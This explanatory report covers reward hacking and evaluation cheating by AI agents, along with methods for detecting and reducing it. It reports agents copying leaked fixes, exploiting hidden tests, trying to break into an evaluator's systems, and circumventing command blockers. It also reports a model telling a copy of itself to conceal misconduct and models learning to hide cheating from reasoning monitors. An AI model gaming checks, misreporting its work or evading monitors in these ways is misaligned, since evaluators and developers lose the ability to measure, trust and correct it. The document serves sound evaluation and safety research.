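An instruction seems to work best when it tells the agent what to do if it can't succeed honestly. "Please do not cheat" gives a stuck agent no other way to finish, and the agent has to decide for itself what counts as cheating. METR also tested a different model on a different task, so wording probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

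### Do more capable models cheat more?

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models gamed the tests more.

In SpecBench, agents build whole programs, from small file readers to an operating system. They can see the tests of each feature, but not the tests that check whether the features work together. Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

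This definition counts some honest failures as reward hacking. One agent in the study wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly a trick. Another agent might try to build the whole program and fail to make its parts work together. Both would have a gap between their results on the visible and hidden tests.

ImpossibleBench has the opposite bias because it counts only successful cheating. A weak model that tries to fool the altered test and fails counts as not having cheated. If two models are equally inclined to cheat, the more skilled one will therefore tend to have a higher measured cheating rate.

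| Measure | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to cheat on an impossible task | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds when it tries | 90% | 40% |
| **ImpossibleBench cheating rate** | **45%** | **20%** |
| Visible tests passed on an ordinary task | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden tests passed on an ordinary task | 90% | 60% |
| **SpecBench gap** | **10 points** | **40 points** |

The stronger model looks worse on ImpossibleBench and better on SpecBench, even though both models are equally inclined to cheat, so the two studies' results could both be correct. The tasks also matter, because a stronger model can finish more of SpecBench honestly, but no model can honestly pass an impossible test.

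Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately included shortcuts that need little skill, which makes their comparison fairer to weaker models. They found large differences between developers, with Grok 4 cheating most and the Claude models least. More time to reason generally makes a model more capable, and each model they tested cheated somewhat more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one. But the effect was small, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with reasoning turned off.

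The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models 475 attempts each at hacking tasks and found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. All five models cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute attributes the differences between them more to how developers trained them than to ability. Thaman's results support this. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of standard tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 percent, but Opus never cheated and o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of cases.

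A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but it can also solve more tasks without cheating, so greater capability can raise or lower the rate of cheating. Greater capability could also make cheating harder to detect, in which case the measured rates for the strongest models would be too low.

### Why one model has several cheating rates

In autumn 2026, two organisations began ranking models by how often they cheat. One of them, the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, launched CheatBench in September. The benchmark covers ten kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and professional work, and places a ready-made answer where the agent can find it. At launch, cheating rates ranged from 48.2 percent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 percent for Grok 4.6, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026).

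The instructions in CheatBench do not expressly forbid using the planted answer, so the agent has to recognise that copying it would defeat the purpose of the task. Some agents may treat the file as a legitimate resource, but others evidently know they should not use it. While designing a protein, a Claude Opus model wrote that it should not look at another agent's results, then opened the file. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, told IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem. CheatBench rates therefore measure how often models cheat without such an instruction.

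Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports large differences between models on the reward-hacking test in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8 percent of scenarios. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeats each variant five times. It counts three behaviors as reward hacking: tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

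Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly cheats 11 percent of the time on CheatBench and 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's tracker. Both figures could be accurate, because the tests present different temptations and count different things. Copying a planted answer on CheatBench takes one easy step, while many of Gray Swan's scenarios involve actions that could damage somebody else's work. Gray Swan's tracker also has only 25 scenarios, so one weakness can account for most of a low cheating rate. If the scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats on one and never on the others will have a rate of 4 percent.

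A model's cheating rate can also change within a single benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was among the models tested at CheatBench's launch, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. The lowest rate then was 48.2 percent, so Muse Spark's must have been at least that high. IT Brew later reported it as 39 percent, second only to Claude Opus 5.5. The model's name had not changed, so the difference probably comes from the tasks, the scoring or the set-up. The software around a model could matter too, because CheatBench ran several models in their developers' own coding tools. In SpecBench, changing the tool or the method of searching for solutions greatly changed the gap between visible and hidden results.

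Even two tests of the same skill can give very different cheating rates. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of attempts at the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Kouremetis's hacking puzzles, the average rate was 33 percent before any warning. The two tests used different models, puzzles and methods of finding cheats.

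An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4-mini never read the hidden solution but exploited the planted bug in 40 percent of its series of games. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 percent of CheatBench's game tasks and 100 percent of its knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports. Its average would be 52.5 percent on a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of task, but 14.5 percent on a test with nine game tasks for every knowledge-work task. For a company that wants a model to write reports, the knowledge-work rate is more relevant than either average.

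## How can gaming be detected and real performance estimated?

Knowing how often a model cheats is not enough to estimate its real ability. If a model passes 70 of 100 tests and cheats on some of them, the company has to work out which passes were honest and how many of the others it could have earned without cheating. Evaluators can check the work against a measure the model never saw, review the full record of what it did, repeat the test with the suspected shortcut removed, or read the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Each method misses things that another can catch.

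### Held-out checks

A held-out check can be small. The support chatbot closes 90 of every 100 requests. If the company phones 50 randomly chosen customers whose tickets the bot closed, and 33 say it solved their problem, the company can estimate that the bot solves about 59 of every 100 requests, with a margin of error of about 12. That is enough to show that 90 is far too high an estimate of how many requests the bot solves. Phoning 450 customers would reduce the margin to about 4. To check a usage count, a company can withhold the tool from a random group, as in the experiments on coding assistants.

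One benchmark can also serve as a check on another. Poolside found that the score of a model in training had jumped 20 percent over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. The new score of about 64 percent would have ranked first. The model's results on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the researchers suspected reward hacking and soon found the exploit.

For programming tasks, the usual held-out check is a set of tests the agent cannot see. A temperature converter that stores only three answers fails a hidden test that requires a fourth. However, hidden tests can't detect a copied solution, because the copied code works. They also can't distinguish cheating from honest failure, which is why the gap between visible and hidden results in SpecBench is hard to interpret.

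A held-out check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tests many versions of a model on it and keeps the highest-scoring one, luck inflates that version's score, as it did for companies that entered many versions in Chatbot Arena. The developer then needs a new check to estimate that version's real performance.

Some work has no automatic check. In November 2026 METR added to its tests tasks that require judgement, including one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such expert judgement is slow, and a convincing wrong answer can mislead graders in a hurry.

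### Reviewing the full record

An agent's *transcript* is the record of its messages, its commands and their results. Reviewers can use it to catch a copied solution that passes every hidden test, because it shows the agent finding the solution. But CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to search them, as it explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025).

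Three models reviewed each transcript. They also received the task's score, its intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model gave its reasons, the numbers of the relevant messages, and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and its staff checked every reported case of successful cheating.

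*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) warns that AI reviewers sometimes report things that are clearly not in the transcript, or start doing the task themselves instead of grading it. Requiring them to cite the relevant lines reduces false claims and makes the remaining claims easier to check.

Missed cases are harder to deal with, because there is no flag for anyone to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many cases its AI monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. That test can't measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that people also fail to recognise. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* therefore treats its results as minimum figures. Transcripts can also be false, as some were in the Hugging Face incident.

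Security alerts can also reveal cheating. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, setting off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Evaluators who suspect a particular shortcut can remove it and run the test again. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, did this in June 2026 and also reviewed transcripts. It studied SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks come from past changes to real software. According to OpenAI, leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. Many of the solutions were on the public web, so some of this progress might have come from looking them up.

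Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes how Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting to decide whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. The auditor saw the problem and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed, so the result could not influence its judgement. It concluded that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the solution instead of working it out. In 57 percent of all runs, the agent found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9 percent it took the fix from the project's stored history.

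Agents sometimes realised from the test itself that a solution existed. In one task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a bug but couldn't, because the copy of the program on the test machine already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then repeated the tests under sealed conditions. It removed the project history and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. The table shows the results for Opus and for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model.

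| Model | Benchmark | Standard score | Sealed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Counting every retrieved solution as a failure would have cut Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro to about 32 percent. Its score on the repeated, sealed test was far higher, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the problems whose answers it had looked up. The repeated test therefore showed how much the model depended on looking up answers, while the review showed only how often it did so.

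The apparent improvement between models was also smaller under sealed conditions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 under standard conditions but only 6 points higher under sealed ones.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its own benchmark uses private code, and Jain says the company prefers such benchmarks. But Cursor's own model, Composer, lost more than any other model on SWE-bench Pro, and the company had little reason to invent that finding. The auditor may also have made mistakes, and Jain gives no error rate for it. An agent that works out a fix and then looks up the official one to compare would be hard to classify. The sealed scores are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the auditor.

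Even a sealed score is only an estimate of honest ability. Without the internet, an agent also loses documentation that a programmer would normally use, so part of the drop in its score may be unrelated to cheating. Some cheating may also remain, because Cursor still let agents download software packages, and CAISI had caught o3 installing a newer version of a program to read the fix. Agents may also look for a way around a block. Rogero notes that when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands.

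Other evaluators have found similar drops. NIST's *Background* reports that when Scale AI, an evaluation company, blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an academic study that closed four kinds of loophole in SWE-bench Pro, after which one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points. The drop varies too much between models for evaluators to subtract a standard amount from every score. Opus 4.6, for example, lost less than a point on both benchmarks Cursor tested.

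### NIST's advice to evaluators

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published by CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends using several AI reviewers to examine transcripts, along with human checks. It suggests starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can remove false alarms later but cannot recover missed cases.

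CAISI also recommends closing loopholes before a test begins. Evaluators can stop agents from editing the files used for scoring, delete anything that gives away the answer, and add hidden tests that check different values. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. In its security tests, agents can still install software and visit approved websites, because blocking everything would make the tests less realistic.

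Evaluators should state in the rules exactly what they intend to enforce. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new rules allow downloading the source code but forbid looking up detailed analyses of the flaw. An agent also fails under them if it crashes the server without exploiting the specified flaw. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the AI reviewers.

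Evaluators then have to enforce the rules, or a model can gain by ignoring them. If violations are rare, people can find and discard the affected runs. For common violations, CAISI suggests adding an AI judge to the scoring system to fail those runs automatically.

CAISI also asks evaluators to publish transcripts or at least describe their set-up. It learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not specify which set-up to use, and scores from the two were not comparable. CAISI's advice is based on its own experience, not on experiments comparing each measure with an alternative.

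### Correcting a score

An evaluator who knows how often an auditor makes mistakes can correct a score for them. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks and the auditor flags 20 of the passes. The auditor catches 90 percent of gamed passes and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. If *g* is the number of gamed passes, then

0.90g + 0.05(70 − g) = 20.

This gives *g* = 16.5/0.85, or about 19, which leaves about 51 honest passes. The agent's score depends on how the evaluator treats the other 19.

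| Treatment of gamed passes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 51 of 100 | 51% |
| Discard | 51 of 81 | 63% |
| Accept as successes | 70 of 100 | 70% |

Counting gamed passes as failures shows how often the agent completes tasks honestly, which is what a buyer usually wants to know. The resulting rate is only a minimum for the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding gamed passes assumes the agent would have solved those tasks as often as the others, which is probably too generous if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Counting them as successes gives a maximum, since it assumes the agent could have solved them all.

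If the auditor's judgements in Cursor's audit are correct, the three treatments would give Opus 4.8 about 32, 71 and 87 percent on SWE-bench Pro. Discarding, at 71 percent, comes closest to the sealed score of 73 percent. This may be because Opus looked up answers to many tasks, not just the hardest ones, and discarding could be much less accurate for another model.

The correction is accurate only if the estimates of the auditor's error rates are accurate. If the auditor in the example catches 60 percent of gamed passes, 30 passes were gamed and the honest score is 40 percent. If it catches 90 percent but wrongly flags 15 percent of honest passes, the honest score is about 57 percent. To estimate those rates, an evaluator needs people to check a random sample of runs, including ones the auditor did not flag.

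Repeating the 20 flagged tasks without the shortcut would narrow the estimated range of 51 to 70 percent. If the agent passed 8 of them, its score would be about 58 percent, still counting about two gamed passes that the auditor missed.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced the same choice in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the choice made a much larger difference. METR estimates a model's *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. The test had more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

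METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
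|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Time horizons can change this much because they are very sensitive to success rates. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, and it completes half of 8-hour tasks. If counting cheats as successes raises its success rate by 20 points at every length, the horizon doubles twice, to 32 hours. A rise of 50 points would double it five times, to 256 hours.

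METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. The lowest follows its usual method, but depends heavily on which attempts METR detected as cheating and on counting them as failures. The estimate that discards those attempts has a wide interval because it has no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The highest is far beyond the range that METR thinks its tasks can reliably measure.

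METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI supplied the scores and had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions.

In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer, Newsroom America reports. These should help measure long horizons, but evaluators will still have to decide how to count cheating. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

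### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers often use another AI model to screen the notes that a model writes before it acts. This can reveal a plan that would be hard to infer from the actions alone. Rogero quotes notes that OpenAI models wrote during training, which Baker and colleagues published in a 2025 paper on monitoring such reasoning. One model wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Without the note, a reviewer might have taken the resulting code for an ordinary bug.

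AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classified as cheating.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is no more reliable. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. An explicit plan to cheat is therefore strong evidence that a model was dishonest, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it was honest.

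### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Developers can use a monitor to detect cheating in a model's reasoning. According to Rogero's summary of work by Baker and colleagues, using that monitor to penalise cheating during training can lead models to disguise their reasoning while they continue to hack.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a test, or 0 if a monitor flags its notes. Honest work passes 30 percent of the time and an exploit passes 90 percent. The monitor flags 95 percent of exploits when the notes describe them, but only 10 percent when the notes don't. It never flags honest work.

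| Behaviour | Average reward without monitor | Average reward with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exploit, with a plan in the notes | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Exploit, without a plan in the notes | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The monitor makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, but hidden cheating still earns the most. If training moves the model from open to hidden cheating, the share of exploits that the monitor flags falls from 95 to 10 percent. The developer might conclude that cheating has almost disappeared, although the model cheats as much as before.

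Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that developers may be inadvertently training models to evade monitors, and that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently. For example, a developer who repeatedly keeps the model version that triggers the fewest flags is also selecting for versions that hide their cheating, even if the monitor is not part of the reward.

METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning. The model's overt misbehaviour reassured METR in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI had also reported attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

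In 2026 developers continued to use monitoring, but did not treat a clean record as proof of good behaviour. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can show. It was deploying monitoring widely, but regarded training the model to behave well as its main protection.

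Fewer flags could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides more. To tell the difference, a developer needs evidence that does not depend on what the model writes, such as hidden tests or a rerun of the same test with the shortcut removed.

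## Which changes to training and grading reduce gaming?

Training can still reward cheating that developers have detected, so they also have to change what scores well. They can block the shortcut, fix the reward, limit how far training optimizes it, or change which results count towards the reward. They can also try to keep a model that has learned to cheat on one kind of task from misbehaving on others.

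### Blocking the shortcut

Alibaba's Qwen team found that closing known loopholes before training was not enough to prevent gaming. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a programming model by reinforcement learning on past bugs from public software projects. Beforehand, the team removed each project's saved links to GitHub, along with labels that could lead to later versions of the code containing the fix.

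As training continued and the model became more capable, agents got around this by restoring the link to GitHub, downloading a fresh copy of the project, or fetching the fix with a general download tool. Another team's paper, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), also reports that agents searched a project's history for the fix during training.

The Qwen team kept internet access because agents needed it to install software and read documentation. But it added a rule that blocks any command containing both the address of a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". The agent then receives a message that the action is prohibited.

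The team published training curves of SWE-bench Verified scores with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve fixes with various Git commands, so its scores no longer measured programming alone. The agent's average number of turns rose from 50 to 130 when trained with the blocker, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long problems. The team also read agents' records and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated cheating.

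The blocker uses few resources, but it only checks for certain words. It would miss a fix copied to another website, or a short program that assembled the address from pieces. It also prevents some legitimate work, such as installing a package directly from its repository.

### Penalising the method as well as the result

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), published three months later by the Qwen team, examined which suspicious behaviours led to success in training. Most no longer helped agents pass once the team had closed the known loopholes. Agents that searched a project's history, for example, passed 57 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all runs. But agents that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72 percent of the time. Only 4 percent of runs involved this, but reinforcement learning would tend to make it more common.

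The team therefore added a monitor that checks each run's commands, internet access and edited files against a list of known tricks. A match reduces the reward, even if the program passes its tests. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer examines recent runs for new tricks and adds any recurring ones to the list.

The table gives averages for three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

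| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate was almost 8 points lower with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have chosen the model that cheated more.

The rise from 40 to 61 percent in unflagged passes exaggerates the improvement in ability, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure. If we discard the flagged runs instead, the model trained without the monitor passed about 65 percent of the remaining runs, and the model trained with it passed about 61 percent. This comparison overstates the ability of the model trained without the monitor if that model used shortcuts mainly on the hardest tasks.

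The team trained the model to avoid the tricks on the monitor's list, then used the same monitor to count how many tricks remained, so any trick the monitor missed would escape both the penalty and the count. Penalising actions does have one advantage over penalising a model's written reasoning. An agent can leave a plan out of its notes, but it can't download a solution without taking some action that the monitor could record.

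### Why one check is not enough

*The Verification Horizon* judges a check by three properties: whether it is practical to use throughout training, covers most of what the user wants, and stays reliable when a capable model tries to exploit it. Automatic tests are practical and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are also practical and can cover more, but a model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are reliable and can assess most of what users want, but paying them to review every training run would cost too much.

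One team trained models to build web pages, at first using AI judges that looked at the code and screenshots. The models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that tries out the page. One model plans clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and another model scores recordings of the result along with the code. Models trained with this judge scored better on test tasks, and their code stopped getting longer.

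In a separate experiment, the team used the interactive judge to select the best of four outputs and trained a model on those selections. The model's score on a benchmark with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. To keep costs down, the team planned all the judge's actions in advance, so it may miss a fault that a person would notice while exploring the page.

A check can also reject good work. In some of the team's programming tasks, the instructions referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't read, or the tests required a spelling mistake in the output. An honest agent is likely to fail such tasks, so training on them may reward only cheats. The team built an AI judge to find and remove these tasks. Training on the remaining tasks improved scores on two versions of SWE-bench and left the third about the same.

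The Qwen team concludes that developers must keep improving their checks as models improve. Its experiments support this for the models it tested. The team also calls reward hacking inevitable, but the proof it cites, by Skalse and colleagues, doesn't show that it is.

### Averaging several reward models

When the reward comes from a reward model, developers can repair the model itself. A simple method is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and average their scores. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models but not errors they share. Suppose each of nine reward models overrates flattery by 2 points and makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 1 point, but the average score still overrates flattery by 2 points.

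Reward models often share errors because they learn from the same human ratings. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble of reward models with several other defences. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means tricks such as storing the expected test results.

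| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

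The ensemble reduced all three kinds of gaming, but it also lowered helpfulness by 12 points, and code gaming remained at more than ten times its original rate.

### Training an auditor against a hacker

Adversarial auditing, the method in the last row, has two stages. In the first, Beigi and colleagues train a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train a second program, the Auditor, to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers, using the reward model's internal activity as well as its score. The Hacker gets a higher reward if it also fools the Auditor, so each has to adapt to the other.

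In the second stage, the Auditor helps to train an ordinary model. If R is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, the new reward is

R × A^γ,

where γ controls how severe the reduction is. With γ = 1, a genuine answer that scores 10 and gets an estimate of 0.9 earns 9. An exploit that scores 14 but gets 0.2 earns only 2.8. This works only if scores are positive. If an answer scored −10, a low estimate from the Auditor would raise its reward to −2, so a developer would first have to shift the scale.

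Much of the benefit came from finding the exploits. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor, sycophancy fell from 67.6 to 43.1 percent. The Auditor lowered it further, to 36.4 percent, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

The models in these experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers knew in advance which three kinds of gaming to measure. They also kept the Auditor fixed during the second stage. They expect the Auditor to cope because it has already faced a Hacker that tried to evade it, but a stronger model might find an exploit that the Hacker missed.

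### Editing a reward model directly

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repairs a reward model without retraining it. Many reward models convert an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculate the score as a weighted sum, w·h. HARVE changes only the weights, w.

The method starts with pairs of answers of similar length, one good and one with a deliberate flaw, such as invented legal authority or missing caveats. It keeps the pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer, then calculates the average difference between the two lists of numbers. This gives a direction for each kind of flaw. HARVE then subtracts the part of the weights that lies along these directions:

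new w = w − αPw,

where P picks out that part and α sets how much to subtract.

The algebra explains why the best α was always greater than 1. Suppose that in the pairs used for the edit, the flawed answers score 4 points more on average. Setting α to 1 makes the two groups score equally on average, while setting it to 1.25 gives the good answers an average lead of 1 point. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, using examples separate from the final test.

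On new pairs of answers with the same kinds of flaw, the eight reward models originally scored the good answer higher 62 percent of the time on average. HARVE raised this to 86 percent, while the better of two retraining methods raised it to 70 percent.

Some other scores fell. The largest model's rate on answers with polished style but poor substance dropped from 88 to 83 percent, and a smaller model's rate on difficult mathematics pairs dropped from 36 to 29 percent. Evidently, the directions that HARVE removes can also carry useful information. The tests used fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show what happens when a language model searches for new ways to exploit the edited reward.

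### Stopping early and staying close

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and optimise it less. The simplest way is to stop training near the peak of the over-optimisation curve that Gao and colleagues found, which requires only a held-out check to locate the peak. In the Qwen team's run without a monitor, the pass rate stayed high while honest performance fell sharply late in training, so it alone would not have shown when to stop.

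Stopping training early also gives up whatever the model might have learned later, and it cannot prevent gaming that is present from the start. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid games, for example, models found rewarding but useless routines before any training on the games.

A *KL penalty* lets training continue but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The developer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy from 67.6 to 53.8 percent but lowered helpfulness by 9 points, since the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. The penalty is also a weak defence against heavy-tailed errors, where a tiny change in behaviour can produce an enormous score.

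### Penalising unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* proposes a different penalty. It starts from a trusted policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and true rewards are correlated. Gaming often takes the agent into situations that the trusted policy rarely encounters, where this correlation may fail. For example, a traffic simulator rewarded self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. The cars learned to block the slip roads, which human drivers almost never do, so motorway traffic moved freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

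The method therefore maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π‖μ_base), with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

The terms are as follows:

- J(π, R̃) is the average proxy reward, R̃, that the trained policy, π, earns.
- μ_π is the policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often it is in each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. μ_base is the same measure for the trusted policy.
- χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far these two records differ. To calculate it, square each share in μ_π, divide by the matching share in μ_base, add up the results and subtract 1.
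- σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under that policy.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero if the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

Suppose σ is 10 and r is 0.8, so λ is 6. Training raises the proxy reward by 15 points and produces a χ² of 4, whose square root is 2. The penalty is 6 × 2 = 12, which leaves 3 points. The paper proves that whenever this remainder is positive, the true reward is also higher than the trusted policy's. If χ² were 9, the penalty would be 18, which is more than the 15-point gain, so an improvement would not be guaranteed, though the true reward might still have risen.

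This penalty depends on where the agent ends up, whereas the usual KL penalty depends only on how it chooses actions. In a diabetes simulator, the proxy reward put too much weight on saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions similar to the trusted policy's, but over time it led to dangerous glucose levels.

√χ² also grows faster than the KL divergence as a situation becomes rarer under the trusted policy. Suppose an agent spends 10 percent of its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends 1 percent. If the trusted policy spent only 0.01 percent of its time there, the KL divergence would be about four times as large, but √χ² would be about eleven times as large.

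The table shows the true reward in the five settings the paper tested. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
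| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In every setting, optimising the proxy without a penalty was worse than keeping the trusted policy. The new penalty did best in all five, but its benefit varied widely. It achieved about 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward for glucose control and only about 11 percent for the pandemic. The difference for the chatbot was small. A chatbot that gives a single reply has no later situations to reach, so only the change from KL to χ² could help.

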